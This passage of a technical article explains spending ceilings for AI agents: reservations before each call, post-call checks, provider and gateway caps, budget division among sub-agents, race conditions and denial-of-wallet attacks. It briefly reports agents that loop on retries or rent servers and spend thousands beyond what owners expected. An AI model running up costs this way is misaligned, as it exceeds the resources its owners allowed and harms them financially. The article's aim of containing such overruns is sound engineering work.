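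The calculation fails if many agents go wrong for the same reason, such as a broken tool they all use. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000 and limited in how often it could order. Their owner could tolerate a combined loss of $250,000. A price alert then prompted all of them to buy at once. Every order obeyed its agent's limits, but the possible losses averaged 2.4 times what the owner could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, they reached 48 times that amount. The multiple grows because the simulation keeps the owner's tolerance fixed as the number of agents increases, so it is not an estimate for any real company. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a simpler example of the failure, in which two agents with a shared budget of 10 each check that 6 is within budget and together spend 12.

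A shared ceiling prevented the excess in all 300 simulated runs with 50 agents. It let through all the routine orders before the alert, but only 14% of the orders in the burst, and an owner might have wanted some of the rest. False stops can be especially costly at this level because one faulty group of agents can halt all the others. Suppose the 10,000-run service has a daily ceiling of $4,000 and a fault uses it up by noon. The ceiling stops about 5,000 runs that afternoon, which at $2 each could have spent at most another $10,000. If most of those runs are legitimate and each false stop costs $5, the loss could approach $25,000.

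A shorter window reduces this problem. The service normally spends about $125 an hour, so an hourly ceiling of $300 leaves room for busy periods. If a fault uses up the $300, work stops only until the next hour begins, and someone has a chance to fix the fault before it uses up a whole day's budget.

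## Alerts, stops after the fact and reservations

The effect of a spending ceiling depends on when the software compares spending with it. People use the word "limit" for three mechanisms that differ in this timing. An alert is a message sent when spending passes a threshold, and it stops nothing. A post-call check adds each call's cost to a running total after the call finishes, then refuses further calls once the total reaches the ceiling. A reservation sets aside the most a call could cost before the call is sent, and returns the unused part afterwards. If that maximum is more than the remaining budget, the software doesn't send the call. Post-call checks and reservations both enforce a hard cap, a ceiling at which further requests fail, but only a reservation accounts for a call's cost before the call is sent.

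A provider can change whether a budget setting stops requests. In May 2024, OpenAI told customers that once a project passed its monthly amount, "subsequent API requests will be rejected". The software developer and blogger Willison (2024) welcomed this in *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*. OpenAI later described the monthly budget as a soft threshold. A post on its developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes the newer wording, under which requests "will continue to be processed without interruption". OpenAI now offers both options, but requests over the monthly amount are rejected only if the owner turns on a separate switch labelled "Enforce a hard limit".

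### One budget under three rules

Suppose an agent has a ceiling of $1.00 and has already spent $0.80. Its next call sends 15,000 input tokens and may produce up to 15,000 output tokens. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, and leaving caching aside, the input costs $0.03 and the output at most $0.15, so the call could cost $0.18. A host that uses reservations works like this:

1. The remaining budget is $0.20. Since $0.18 fits, the host sets it aside and sends the call.
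2. The model produces only 7,000 output tokens, so the call costs $0.10. The host returns $0.08, and the budget is now $0.10.
3. The agent wants to make an identical call. It could cost $0.18, which no longer fits, so the host refuses it.

The refused call would also have cost $0.10, bringing the total to exactly the $1.00 limit. A check after each call would have let it through and then stopped the agent. But if that call had used its full output allowance, the total would have reached $1.08. An alert set at 80% would have sent a message at the start and let all the calls through.

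For an agent that makes one call at a time, a post-call check can overshoot by almost the cost of one call. A reservation doesn't overshoot, but it can leave almost one call's reservation unspent. Which is better depends on how large a call is compared with the ceiling. On a monthly ceiling of $500, $0.18 hardly matters either way. On a $1 ceiling for a single run it is 18%, and a call the size of the 2-million-token one in Khan's catalogue could take the same run to almost $5 under a post-call check. (Agents that make several calls at once can overshoot by several calls, a problem for the next section.)

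The host can sometimes avoid the refusal by lowering the call's output limit. TokenOps, an open-source tool from Microsoft that runs inside the host, compares each call's worst-case cost with the run's remaining budget, and either lowers the output limit or halts the run. In the example, a limit of 7,000 output tokens would reduce the worst-case cost to $0.10, and the call could go ahead. But if the model needed 9,000 tokens to finish, the owner would pay $0.10 for an answer that is cut off.

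### The bound and its assumptions

Khan states the guarantee that reservations give as a chain of two inequalities:

**actual charges ≤ reservations ≤ cap**

Each term is a total over all the calls in a run. "Reservations" must mean the money still set aside, which is the full estimate while a call is under way and the reported cost once it has finished. The original estimates can add up to far more than the cap. With a fresh budget of $1.00, the example agent could make nine calls at $0.10 each, and their original estimates would total $1.62.

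The second inequality holds because the total set aside starts at zero, the host refuses any call that would push it past the cap, and returning money only lowers it. The first is harder to establish because it depends on things outside the host's control. Khan lists four assumptions, apart from a technical condition on the size of the numbers.

The estimate of the input must never be too low. Khan's software counts the bytes in the whole request, which is safe for plain text because a token is at least one byte long. But on Anthropic's models, requests with nested tool descriptions contained up to 1.88 times as many billable tokens as estimated, so Khan doubles the estimate there. Searches that run on the provider's servers are harder to cover because their results count as input and the host cannot determine their length in advance.

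A reservation is reliable only if the provider honours the output limit, and the main risk is hidden reasoning. Many models reason before they answer, and the provider bills for this reasoning even though it does not appear in the visible output. Khan puts it at 5 to 50 times the volume of the visible text and argues that the output limit does not bound it. Suppose the host allows 1,000 output tokens and reserves one cent for them, at $10 per million. If the model also generates 20,000 reasoning tokens, the output costs 21 cents, and the run can exceed its cap even though the host's arithmetic was correct.

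The assumption holds if the provider's output limit covers reasoning as well as visible text, which an owner should check for each model. If it doesn't, Khan recommends capping reasoning with the provider's own controls and adding that cap to every reservation. A cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents to each call's reservation, whether or not the model uses them. On workloads with a lot of reasoning, Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

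The provider must also report usage truthfully, because the host uses that report to decide how much to return. Khan simulated a provider that reported only part of each charge, running 1,000 sessions at each level of reporting with a cap of $0.02. With full reports, no session exceeded the cap. When the provider reported half of each charge, 666 sessions exceeded it, and when it reported a fifth, every session did, by an average of 138%. The host could not detect the underreporting. Correcting its count against the true bill after every three calls reduced the average excess from 138% to 23%, but real billing data rarely arrive that quickly. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear.

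Even an honest provider can under-report usage, because if the host cancels a response partway through, the final message with the usage figures may never arrive. The gateway in Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* therefore charges for the text already delivered, at about four characters per token, so that a developer can't avoid a ceiling by aborting calls. A host could also avoid relying on truthful reports by never returning the unused money, but the example agent would then stop after five calls instead of nine.

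Finally, the host must use the provider's prices, and a single input price for each model isn't always enough. Writing text to the cache on Sonnet 5.5 costs 25% more than ordinary input. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a higher rate for prompts over a certain length, which only recent versions of Anthropic's gateway take into account. A safe reservation uses the highest price that could apply.

### Khan's comparison of designs

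Khan tested a reserving library, written for the paper, against five existing set-ups. The task was a recorded failure in which an agent keeps retrying a step. Each set-up ran it 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4 with a cap of $0.02. The five existing set-ups exceeded the cap in every run, and the library never did.

The 150 failures are much closer to five independent ones, because Khan had turned off most of the randomness in the model's output and the 30 runs of each set-up were nearly identical. Khan acknowledges this and relies more on a separate set of 160 runs with varying randomness, in which the library again never exceeded the cap.

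The comparison also mixes two kinds of control. Three of the set-ups used the step or turn limits in the agent-building frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. These limits were not designed to limit spending, although Khan's catalogue shows that owners use them for it. The other two set-ups counted cost after each call. A second test, with ten runs per model and a cap of $0.0054, shows the difference. The figures are average spending as a share of the cap.

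| Set-up | What it checks | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Number of steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI | Number of steps | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen | Number of turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph with a cost counter | Cost after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM gateway | Cost after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
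| Khan's library | Worst case before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

With the same settings, spending under AutoGen's turn limit was a third of the cap on one model and nine times the cap on another. The checks made after each call did much better, exceeding the cap by part of the cost of one call. That excess looks large here only because the cap was about half a cent.

The library's 0% on Claude Haiku came from refusing the first call, so the agent did no work. In separate runs without a ceiling, the same model finished at 66% of the cap, so the refusal may well have been a false stop.

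A four-line Python counter using the same estimator also had no overshoot in 30 runs, and Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* software matched the library in a test with one agent. A Python simulation with a cruder estimator reached 168% of the small cap on Claude Haiku and 153% on Llama. For an owner with a single agent, the important safeguard is therefore a check before each call, using an estimate that is never too low. The library's more elaborate protections, which make certain programming mistakes impossible, help only when several agents share a budget.

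### The price of a safe estimate

A reservation that is never too low will usually be too high. Khan compared three ways of making the estimate, using 5,190 recorded calls.

| Estimator | Reservation compared with actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule based on the length of the request | 6.2 times on average, 2.5 times at the median | Negligible |
| Adaptive version of that rule | 2.1 times at the median | Negligible |
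| Exact token count | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds on average |

The fixed rule wastes so much because English text has about four bytes per token, and Khan doubles the result on Anthropic's models. The gap between the rule's average and median means that a minority of calls had very large reservations. An exact count removes most of the waste but requires an extra network exchange, which adds about one and a half to three minutes to a run of 100 calls. That delay is fine for an overnight job but irritating for someone waiting. The length of the output also remains uncertain, so the reservation can only be this close if the output runs near its limit or makes up little of the cost.

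In a small trial in Rig, another agent framework, over-reservation left part of the budget unused. Khan gave an agent 40 short tasks and a cap of $0.05. The host ran 22 tasks for $0.0404 and refused the other 18. The completed tasks cost about $0.0018 each, so the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more. But the reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, or a little over one cent per task, which was more than the amount left.

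A smaller safety margin would have left less of the reserved money unused. In another test, Khan varied the multiplier from 1 to 3 on Claude and saw no overshoot in 75 runs at any setting. As the multiplier rose, the share of the reserved money that the calls used fell from 60% to 30%. An owner whose requests are similar from day to day could probably use a low multiplier if an occasional small overshoot is acceptable.

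Reservations work best when the price is known beforehand. Amazon Braket, an AWS service that rents out quantum computers, can reject a task before it runs if the cost of the requested repetitions would exceed the customer's spending limit. Tasks that use language model calls have no set price in advance, which helps explain why most of the commercial controls described next only count the cost afterwards.

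### Host, gateway and provider compared

The table compares the controls that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft offered in 2026.

| Control | Place | At the limit | How spending can still pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenOps | Host | Shortens the call or halts the run | The local count can be out of date |
| Anthropic's gateway | Gateway | Refuses the developer's next request | The gateway learns the cost only after each response |
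| Cloudflare's spend limits | Gateway | Refuses requests or switches to a cheaper model | Simultaneous calls start before earlier costs are in the count |
| Microsoft's token quotas | Gateway | Refuses requests | Simultaneous calls, and a separate count at each gateway |
| OpenAI's hard limit | Provider | Refuses requests from the project or organisation | Some requests pass while the limit takes effect |
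| Anthropic's spend limits | Provider | Refuses requests from the workspace or organisation | A limit on the default workspace can miss some usage |
| Google Cloud's spend caps | Provider | Pauses one service in one project | Cost figures arrive late |
| AWS's spend limits | Provider | Stops everything in the project | Enforcement depends on how soon AWS counts the cost |
| Microsoft's cost budgets | Provider | Send an alert | Nothing stops |

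A host can enforce a ceiling on a single run because it can match calls to the run. This is harder for a gateway because, as Microsoft points out, a gateway usually counts by key, while one run may use several keys and services. But the host's check is reliable only if its count is current. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared one after each call. A strict check reads the shared count before each call, which adds a network exchange.

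The three gateways in the table refuse new calls once finished calls have used up the budget, but none cuts off a call already under way. Before forwarding a request, Anthropic's gateway looks up the developer's spending in a database. If the database doesn't answer within two seconds, the gateway forwards the request anyway, unless the operator has set it to refuse. Anthropic explains that the default keeps a database failure from stopping everyone's work, whereas the stricter setting guarantees that no spending goes uncounted. An owner who needs a hard cap should choose the stricter setting, because under the default developers can exceed the cap while the database isn't answering.

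Microsoft's gateway has a different weakness. It counts tokens rather than dollars. Microsoft says it is working on dollar budgets that act on each request as it is made. Its existing dollar budgets rely on billing data and can trigger a customer's own shutdown procedure, but Microsoft says they are "not instant spending caps".

Nobody can avoid a provider's cap by going around the gateway, but these caps tend to act late. Google introduced monthly caps for its Gemini models in March 2026, promising what Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, called precise control over monthly expenses. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, the caps take effect about ten minutes late, and customers pay for whatever they use in the meantime. An owner can allow for this with a simple calculation:

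**cap = largest acceptable bill − fastest spending rate × delay**

If the owner can accept $1,000 and the agents never spend more than $10 a minute, the cap should be $900. The accounting agent described earlier spent over $8,300 in ten minutes, so even a cap close to zero would have helped little.

In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a customer reports setting a limit of €600 and reaching €1,006.55 at the end of May 2026. If the cap was only the stated ten minutes late, the project must have been spending about €40 a minute. That is possible, since the customer says the charges were unauthorised, but a longer delay seems at least as likely. A cap can also block requests too early. *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) describes about 15 hours of refusals, although the customer had used only ¥9,089.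 These are single, unconfirmed complaints, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

Google Cloud's newer billing caps cover four services, including Gemini. New requests stop at the cap, but calls already under way finish and are charged to the customer. The system uses estimated list prices to act before the bill is ready, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap could have the service paused at about $800 of real spending. An owner who lifts the cap to finish one urgent job may have no protection for the rest of the month, because the cap does not trigger again in that time unless the owner raises the amount.

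Google Cloud does not stop charges for servers and storage that are already running, so this kind of cap would not have contained the bill for the five rented servers described earlier. AWS, where the agent rented them, now offers some customers a broader limit. When a project reaches the limit, AWS stops all its resources but keeps the data, which it deletes if the owner does nothing for 90 days. Owners can also ask AWS to act earlier, for example by blocking new resources about seven days before it expects the project to reach its limit. These early measures suit costs that rise gradually, but the rented servers ran up their whole bill in a day, too fast for such a forecast to be much use.

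One of AWS's early measures, about four days before the limit, targets whatever costs the most. If that is a database, AWS stops it, and the owner can start it again. If it is a server, AWS saves copies of its disks and terminates it, and the owner has to launch a new one from those copies. If it is reserved capacity for a custom language model, AWS deletes the capacity and the model's weights, and the owner has to train the model again. Owners should know what a control will stop before they turn it on.

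A host can also mistake a spending cap for a temporary rate limit. When an organisation reaches the monthly cap that Anthropic sets for its tier, Anthropic rejects requests with error 429, the code it also uses when a host should slow down and try again. Retrying cannot work until the next month or until Anthropic raises the cap, so a host that treats every 429 as temporary will keep retrying, possibly while other services continue to charge. Anthropic includes a more specific code in the message so that the host can tell the two cases apart. When a customer reaches a limit it set for itself, Anthropic returns error 400.

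Since each place misses something, many owners will want more than one control. A reservation in the host can keep each run to a few dollars, a gateway can limit each developer or team, and a provider's cap can limit any spending that bypasses both. Only the reservation needs to be exact, because overshooting by a few dollars matters far less on a monthly cap of several thousand.

### Should hard caps be the default?

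Willison (October 2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that any service that charges by use should cut customers off at a set monthly amount unless they ask otherwise. Coding agents make it easy to build and run things that cost money, even for people who have never managed a cloud account. A budget email sent at midnight is no help if the owner reads it in the morning. Willison would let customers remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded checkbox to accept responsibility for later charges.

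Willison also gives the main objection, that businesses don't want their applications to start failing because of a budget. Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but offers no data to support this.

The web-hosting company Vercel says in *Spend Management now pauses production deployments by default* that it made the change in response to customer feedback. But Donald, a Google customer, complained on the company's developer forum about its new caps and asked why Google could not "just charge us and let us pay". Donald was objecting to caps that Google sets, whereas Willison's proposal lets customers choose the amount or remove the cap. The difference matters when a cap is wrong. In *Tier 3-eligible billing account stuck on Tier 1*, another customer reports that a cap for the wrong tier had paused every project on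 the account, and the customer had to ask Google to correct it.

The objection is right for many businesses. A shop that takes $2,000 an hour through an AI assistant would lose $20,000 in sales if the assistant stopped for ten hours overnight, which is worse than overspending on it by $10,000. A provider may also forgive part of a surprise bill, as Amazon did for the rented servers, but nobody refunds lost sales. A hobbyist loses almost nothing when a demonstration goes offline.

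But a default mainly affects people who never open the settings. A company that earns $2,000 an hour from a service probably has someone who reads them and can turn the cap off. A beginner who has asked an agent to put a small website online may not know there is anything to set. It therefore makes sense to cap spending by default and let the company opt out. The argument is weaker for accounts that already run important services, because adding a cap without warning could cause the outages that businesses fear, so new accounts are a better place to start.

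Providers have only partly adopted default spending caps. Willison welcomed the recent caps from Google Cloud and AWS, but customers have to opt in to them, as they do with OpenAI's hard limit. Google Cloud recommends first using its anomaly alerts to find services whose costs are rising quickly, then capping those. AWS says it designed its limits mainly for experiments and learning. Anthropic's tiers come closer to a default, since most organisations start with a mandatory monthly cap. But the cap on the highest standard tier is $200,000, which is too high to protect many people from an unexpectedly large bill.

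The hardest part of Willison's proposal is choosing a default limit low enough to protect customers but high enough to avoid outages. AWS partly addresses this by requiring a limit of at least $20 or a conservative estimate of the customer's likely spending, whichever is greater, so that ordinary variation rarely stops a project. A default set by the same rule could rise with legitimate use, but a runaway agent that spends slowly enough would raise it too.

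Cloudflare (2026) lets customers switch to a cheaper model when they reach a limit, so that people can keep working. This would suit the shop better than an error message, as long as the cheaper model is good enough to serve its customers. But an agent stuck in a loop will keep spending money on the cheaper model, so that model needs its own hard cap.

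## Dividing one budget among several agents

An agent with a large task can start other agents, called sub-agents, and delegate part of the work to each. The sub-agents' spending goes on the same bill as their parent's. A reservation keeps a single agent under its ceiling, but with several agents the host also has to make sure that no two spend the same money.

### The conservation rule

What a parent gives its sub-agents, plus what it spends itself, may not exceed what it had:

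**parent's own spending + budgets of its sub-agents ≤ parent's budget**

Suppose a parent agent has 100 cents. It spends 10 and gives two sub-agents 50 and 40. The one with 50 spends 20 and gives the other 30 to a sub-agent of its own. Together, the four agents can spend at most 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 cents. If the rule holds at every level and each agent stays within its budget, the total can't exceed what the first agent had.

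*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to six quantities at once, including passes through the agent loop, calls, tokens and seconds. The software checks the whole plan before the first model call, so rejecting a plan that breaks the rule takes almost no compute. In the paper's example, the top agent has 30 passes, 100 calls and 500,000 tokens, and its three sub-agents receive 30 passes, 100 calls and 160,000 tokens between them. The rule should include the parent's own spending because the sub-agents' budgets fit here but leave the top agent no passes or calls to combine their results, even though 340,000 tokens remain unassigned.

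A sub-agent can overspend its share even when the planned shares fit within the total budget. The proof by Talluri and colleagues assumes that every tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget. If that amount varies, the basic guarantee covers only average spending. They also add up the running times of parallel agents, which is safe but wasteful, since five agents that run simultaneously for ten minutes each count as fifty minutes even though they finish in ten.

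Subtracting a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget can increase that budget if the software accepts negative amounts. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that had this bug in version 0.0.3, so a parent with $10 could give a sub-agent −$5 and end up with $15. The next version fixed this.

### How simultaneous calls break the rule

Suppose five sub-agents share 100 cents, and each wants to make a call that costs 30:

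1. Each sub-agent reads the shared count and finds 100 cents.
2. Each checks that 30 is less than 100, and sends its call.
3. Each subtracts 30 from the count when its call returns.

Together they spend 150 cents. If they had taken turns, three calls would have gone through for 90 cents, and the fourth would have failed the check. Programmers call this fault a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which operations run. In most programs, the gap between checking a number and updating it is tiny. Here it lasts as long as a model call, which can take seconds or minutes, so sub-agents that start together will usually trigger the fault.

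One remedy is a lock, which lets only one agent at a time read and change the count. An agent takes the lock, checks that at least 30 cents remain, reserves them, and releases the lock before sending its call. Three agents reserve a total of 90 cents, and the host refuses the other two. The lock has to cover both the check and the reservation. If it covers only the check, all five agents can still find 100 cents available before any of them makes a reservation. If an agent keeps the lock until its call returns, the agents can no longer work in parallel.

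The parent can also divide the money among the sub-agents before the work starts. The sub-agents then don't compete for a shared balance, but if a dollar is split into five 20-cent slices, none of them can make a 30-cent call.

The third remedy rejects the faulty version before it can run. In the programming language Rust, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks which part of the code owns each value. Khan's library defines a budget that code can use only once. Spending from it uses it up and returns a new budget with the remainder, and splitting it returns two smaller budgets that add up to the original. Code that copies a budget, or uses one after giving it away, does not compile.

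### Khan's test of the race

Khan tested these remedies with three sub-agents running at once on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each tried to make one call, which the software estimated would cost 31 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent) but which usually cost 23. Khan ran each version 30 times, testing the lock in two languages and the Rust slices at two caps.

| Version | Cap | Calls allowed | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
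|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared count in Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared count in Python, with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared count in Rust, with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate slices in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate slices in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

(The locked Rust version spent only 1 unit because Khan used a much shorter prompt for it.)

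As in Khan's comparison of designs, the 30 runs of each version were nearly identical. They demonstrate how the fault works, but not how often it occurs in real programs. The version without a lock exceeds the cap only if the three calls together total more than the cap, so a test with a cap of 100 units would miss the fault. Adding two more sub-agents would then bring the total to 115 units, which is over the cap.

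Rust's type system prevents the programmer's mistake, whereas a lock works only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. Khan translated the faulty program into Rust in three ways, by sharing the budget, copying it, and reusing it after a split, and the compiler rejected all three. The type system did not give a tighter cap, since the locked Python version stayed within 60 units just as reliably.

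Code can get around this protection if it has access to the function that creates budgets, because it can create another one. The compiler also rejects some legitimate programs, such as one in which two agents share the cost of a message sent to both. For these, Khan provides a shared pool with a built-in lock. Most of the projects in Khan's catalogue use Python, which has no such compiler check, so a lock is the practical remedy for most owners.

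The locked versions also refused more calls than they had to. In the Python version, the first call returned its 8 unused units when it finished, leaving 37, enough to reserve another 31. If the host had made the refused agents wait instead of turning them away, it could have completed two calls using 46 units in total.

### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan make the budget one part of a broader agreement that a parent issues with each piece of work. An Agent Contract has seven parts, illustrated here with an agent that reviews code:

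- **Inputs:** what the agent receives, such as a repository and the number of a proposed change.
- **Outputs:** what it must deliver, such as a summary and a list of problems, with a minimum quality.
- **Skills:** the tools and other abilities it may use.
- **Resources:** its ceilings, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls and $5.
- **Time:** when it starts and how long it may run.
- **Success criteria:** weighted conditions, enough of which must hold for the work to count as done.
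- **Termination conditions:** events that end the contract even if the work is unfinished, such as a cancellation.

A contract begins as *drafted* and becomes *active* when the host reserves its resources. It then ends in one of four states: *fulfilled* if the work met the success criteria, *violated* if the agent broke a constraint, *expired* if time ran out, or *terminated* if someone cancelled it. Once the contract reaches one of these final states, the host can release the unused budget. However, the definitions overlap. Running out of time also breaks a constraint, and an agent that uses exactly its 100,000-token ceiling is within the limit under one definition but in violation under another. Anyone who builds this would have to settle such cases first.

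When an agent delegates work, it issues its own contracts to sub-agents, and the resources in those contracts may not total more than the agent has. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected usage. The parent can divide the rest equally, by estimated difficulty, or according to what the sub-agents request. For example, if a parent with 100,000 tokens reserves 10% and divides the rest among three sub-agents whose tasks have difficulties of 3, 2 and 1, they receive 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens. Ye and Tan's monitor checks usage after each call, so an agent can still exceed its budget.

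All four experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, small Google models from 2025. In the first, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. The pair attempted 70 programming problems both with and without a contract. The contract reduced average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 53% of the problems with it and 60% without it. That difference could be chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

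The 50,000-token ceiling did not produce the 90% saving, because no run with a contract reached it. Ye and Tan report an average of 3,461 tokens and a variance of 10.1 million for these 70 runs, which is possible only if every run used less than about 30,000 tokens. The contract also allowed three rounds of revision instead of six, limited the number of model calls, and let the agents see how much budget remained. One or more of these must explain the saving, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

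Only the second experiment tests delegation among several agents with their own budgets. A researcher, an analyst and a reporter worked on 50 topics with 100,000 tokens between them. The budgets never added up to more than the total, which Ye and Tan describe as zero conservation violations. This is a weak test, because software that checks the sum before handing out budgets should always pass. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The agents also worked in sequence, so the experiment could not reveal a race condition.

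The third gave one agent 24 crisis-communication tasks. A quality threshold and a limit on revisions cut token use by 23% with no detectable loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own work and never submitted it.

In the fourth, a model attempted 50 logic puzzles under three kinds of contract. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 76% with a little reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86% with more reasoning and 90 seconds. Success rose by 16 percentage points and timeouts fell by the same amount, from 26% to 10%, so the longer time limit alone might explain the improvement, though Ye and Tan present it as a trade-off between quality and resources.

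### Idle slices and shared pools

Suppose five sub-agents divide $10 into slices of $2. Four of them need $1 each, and the fifth has a harder task that needs $4. The fifth agent stops at $2 while the others hold $4 they will never use. The division alone causes this false stop, since the whole job costs only $8.

More agents make the problem worse. Suppose 16 agents cost $1 each on average, with a standard deviation of $0.50, and their costs are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. To cover one agent's costs 95% of the time, a slice must be 1 + 1.645 × 0.50 = $1.82, so 16 slices take about $29. By the fleet calculation given earlier, a shared pool with the same 5% risk needs only 16 + 1.645 × 0.50 × √16 = $19.29. Even with $29 in slices, the chance that at least one agent runs out is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

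One agent can drain a shared pool, just as it can drain an organisation-wide limit. When Khan ran four sub-agents from a pool of $0.05, they spent $0.04 in total, but their calls were unevenly split, at 11, 4, 6 and 2. The host served whichever agent asked first, regardless of how important its work was.

Ye and Tan suggest starting with slices and returning whatever an agent leaves unspent to a pool:

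**pool = reserve + unspent budgets of the agents that have finished**

If the agent with 45,000 tokens finishes after using 25,000, the unused 20,000 go back to the shared reserve, which grows from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens that other agents can use. This helps only if the agents with tokens left over finish before the others run out. An agent that runs out before then can draw only on the original 10,000.

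Another compromise is to count each charge at several levels. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a host that runs agents much as an operating system runs programs. Every charge counts against the agent that acts and all its ancestors. If a sub-agent's own sub-agent makes 10 calls, its budget and those of the two agents above it each fall by 10.

A host that counts this way could give each of the five sub-agents a ceiling of $4 under the shared $10. The ceilings add up to $20, so the conservation rule would forbid handing them out as separate budgets. But total spending can't exceed $10, because each call must also fit within what the parent has left. The agent with the hard task can finish, and a runaway agent leaves at least $6 for the others. This is probably the best arrangement for most owners with agents on one machine.

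### When nobody knows whether a call ran

A host can crash after sending a paid call but before receiving the result. When it restarts, it has a 30-cent reservation for the call but cannot determine whether the provider ran the call. If the provider did run it and the host returns the money to the shared budget, the agents can spend the same 30 cents twice.

Zhang deals with this by recording the reservation in a database before sending anything, then settling it according to what the host can establish:

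1. If the host can show that the call never started, it releases the whole reservation.
2. If it knows how much the call used, it charges that amount and releases the rest.
3. If the call may have run and no measurement is available, it charges the maximum.

In the third case, the host also doesn't repeat the call automatically, because a call that timed out may still have gone through, and repeating it could produce a second payment. The agents may lose 30 cents of budget for a call that never ran, but that is usually better than exceeding the ceiling.

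Zhang tested recovery by crashing the software at six points, and it passed all six tests. The tests used a simulated provider and don't measure how often a real crash leaves the outcome unknown. Agent libOS counts resources such as calls, tokens, bytes and processor time, but not dollars, so an owner would need to add a separate spending ceiling.

### Several machines

A lock inside one program can't protect a budget that agents on other machines also use. Khan suggests a central service that keeps the count and issues reservations to each machine, but has not built a production version. The agents would then share one count, as long as every machine can reach the service.

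Lost messages can break the conservation rule even when every division of the budget was correct. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which agents A and B are each permitted one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply is lost, so the controller treats A as failed and returns A's permission to the parent. B receives that permission and uses it to make a second payment. Then A's original payment goes through, making three payments when only two were permitted.

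Their solution is to keep money that may already be spent in a separate category, called quarantined:

**available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued**

Money in transit is moving between agents, reserved money is set aside for calls not yet sent, and committed money is spent. Forfeited money has been written off, with its outcome still unknown. In the example, one unit is committed and one is quarantined, so nothing is available and B can't make a second payment. The quarantined unit becomes available again only if a trusted record shows that A's payment did not happen and can no longer happen. Each payment also carries a fixed identifier, so a repeated message doesn't cause a second charge.

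A related error can occur when two branches of a task hand their results to the same specialist. If both pass on a reference to the same 20-cent allowance, a host that adds the two amounts gives the specialist 40 cents. Zhu and Wang track where each unit of the budget came from so that the host counts it only once.

They also prove a limit on any such system. Suppose two machines lose contact while one unit remains unassigned. Neither can check whether the other has already spent it, so if both are allowed to spend it, they could spend two units in total. To let a machine keep working while it is cut off, the owner must give it a slice of the budget in advance. The shared $10 with $4 ceilings would not work during a loss of contact, because each machine needs an up-to-date total before every call.

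Zhu and Wang's guarantees depend on every payment passing through a gateway that checks it and keeps reliable records. They tested the design with automated checks of a simplified model and with two programs that shared a local database, but not with real agents or a commercial provider. The method can leave money in quarantine permanently if nobody can establish what happened. That risk is sensible to accept to avoid a duplicate $500 payment. For a three-cent model call, an owner might reasonably return the money after an hour and accept occasionally going slightly over budget.

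## Outsiders who run up the bill or use up the budget

A denial-of-wallet attack makes a victim pay for useless work or exhausts the victim's budget. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined it as forced financial exhaustion and identified it as a threat to serverless computing. A serverless customer uploads a small program, and a cloud company runs as many copies as incoming requests require and charges for each run. A flood of requests that would once have crashed a rented server now produces a large bill.

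A denial-of-service attack overloads a system until it stops responding, but a system under a denial-of-wallet attack may keep working perfectly. Kelly and colleagues argue that this newer attack could therefore get past defences built against denial of service. Stealing an API key differs from both because the thief usually wants free use of the model, and the victim's bill is a side effect. Most of the overruns described earlier involved no attacker.

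### How a ceiling changes the harm

*Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) describes the attack's target as the computing budget an administrator has set aside. Once the attack exhausts that budget, the victim pays for the extra usage unless a hard cap is in place, in which case the victim's work stops.

A spending ceiling can turn an attack that runs up the bill into an outage. Suppose a company's agents make 200 runs a day at $0.50 each, and an outsider finds a way to make every run cost $5. Without a ceiling, the company pays $1,000 a day instead of $100. With a daily ceiling of $150, the budget runs out after 30 runs, and the other 170 never start. If each run is worth $10 to the company, it loses about $1,700 from the missing runs, which is more than the $900 the attack would have added to the bill without a ceiling.

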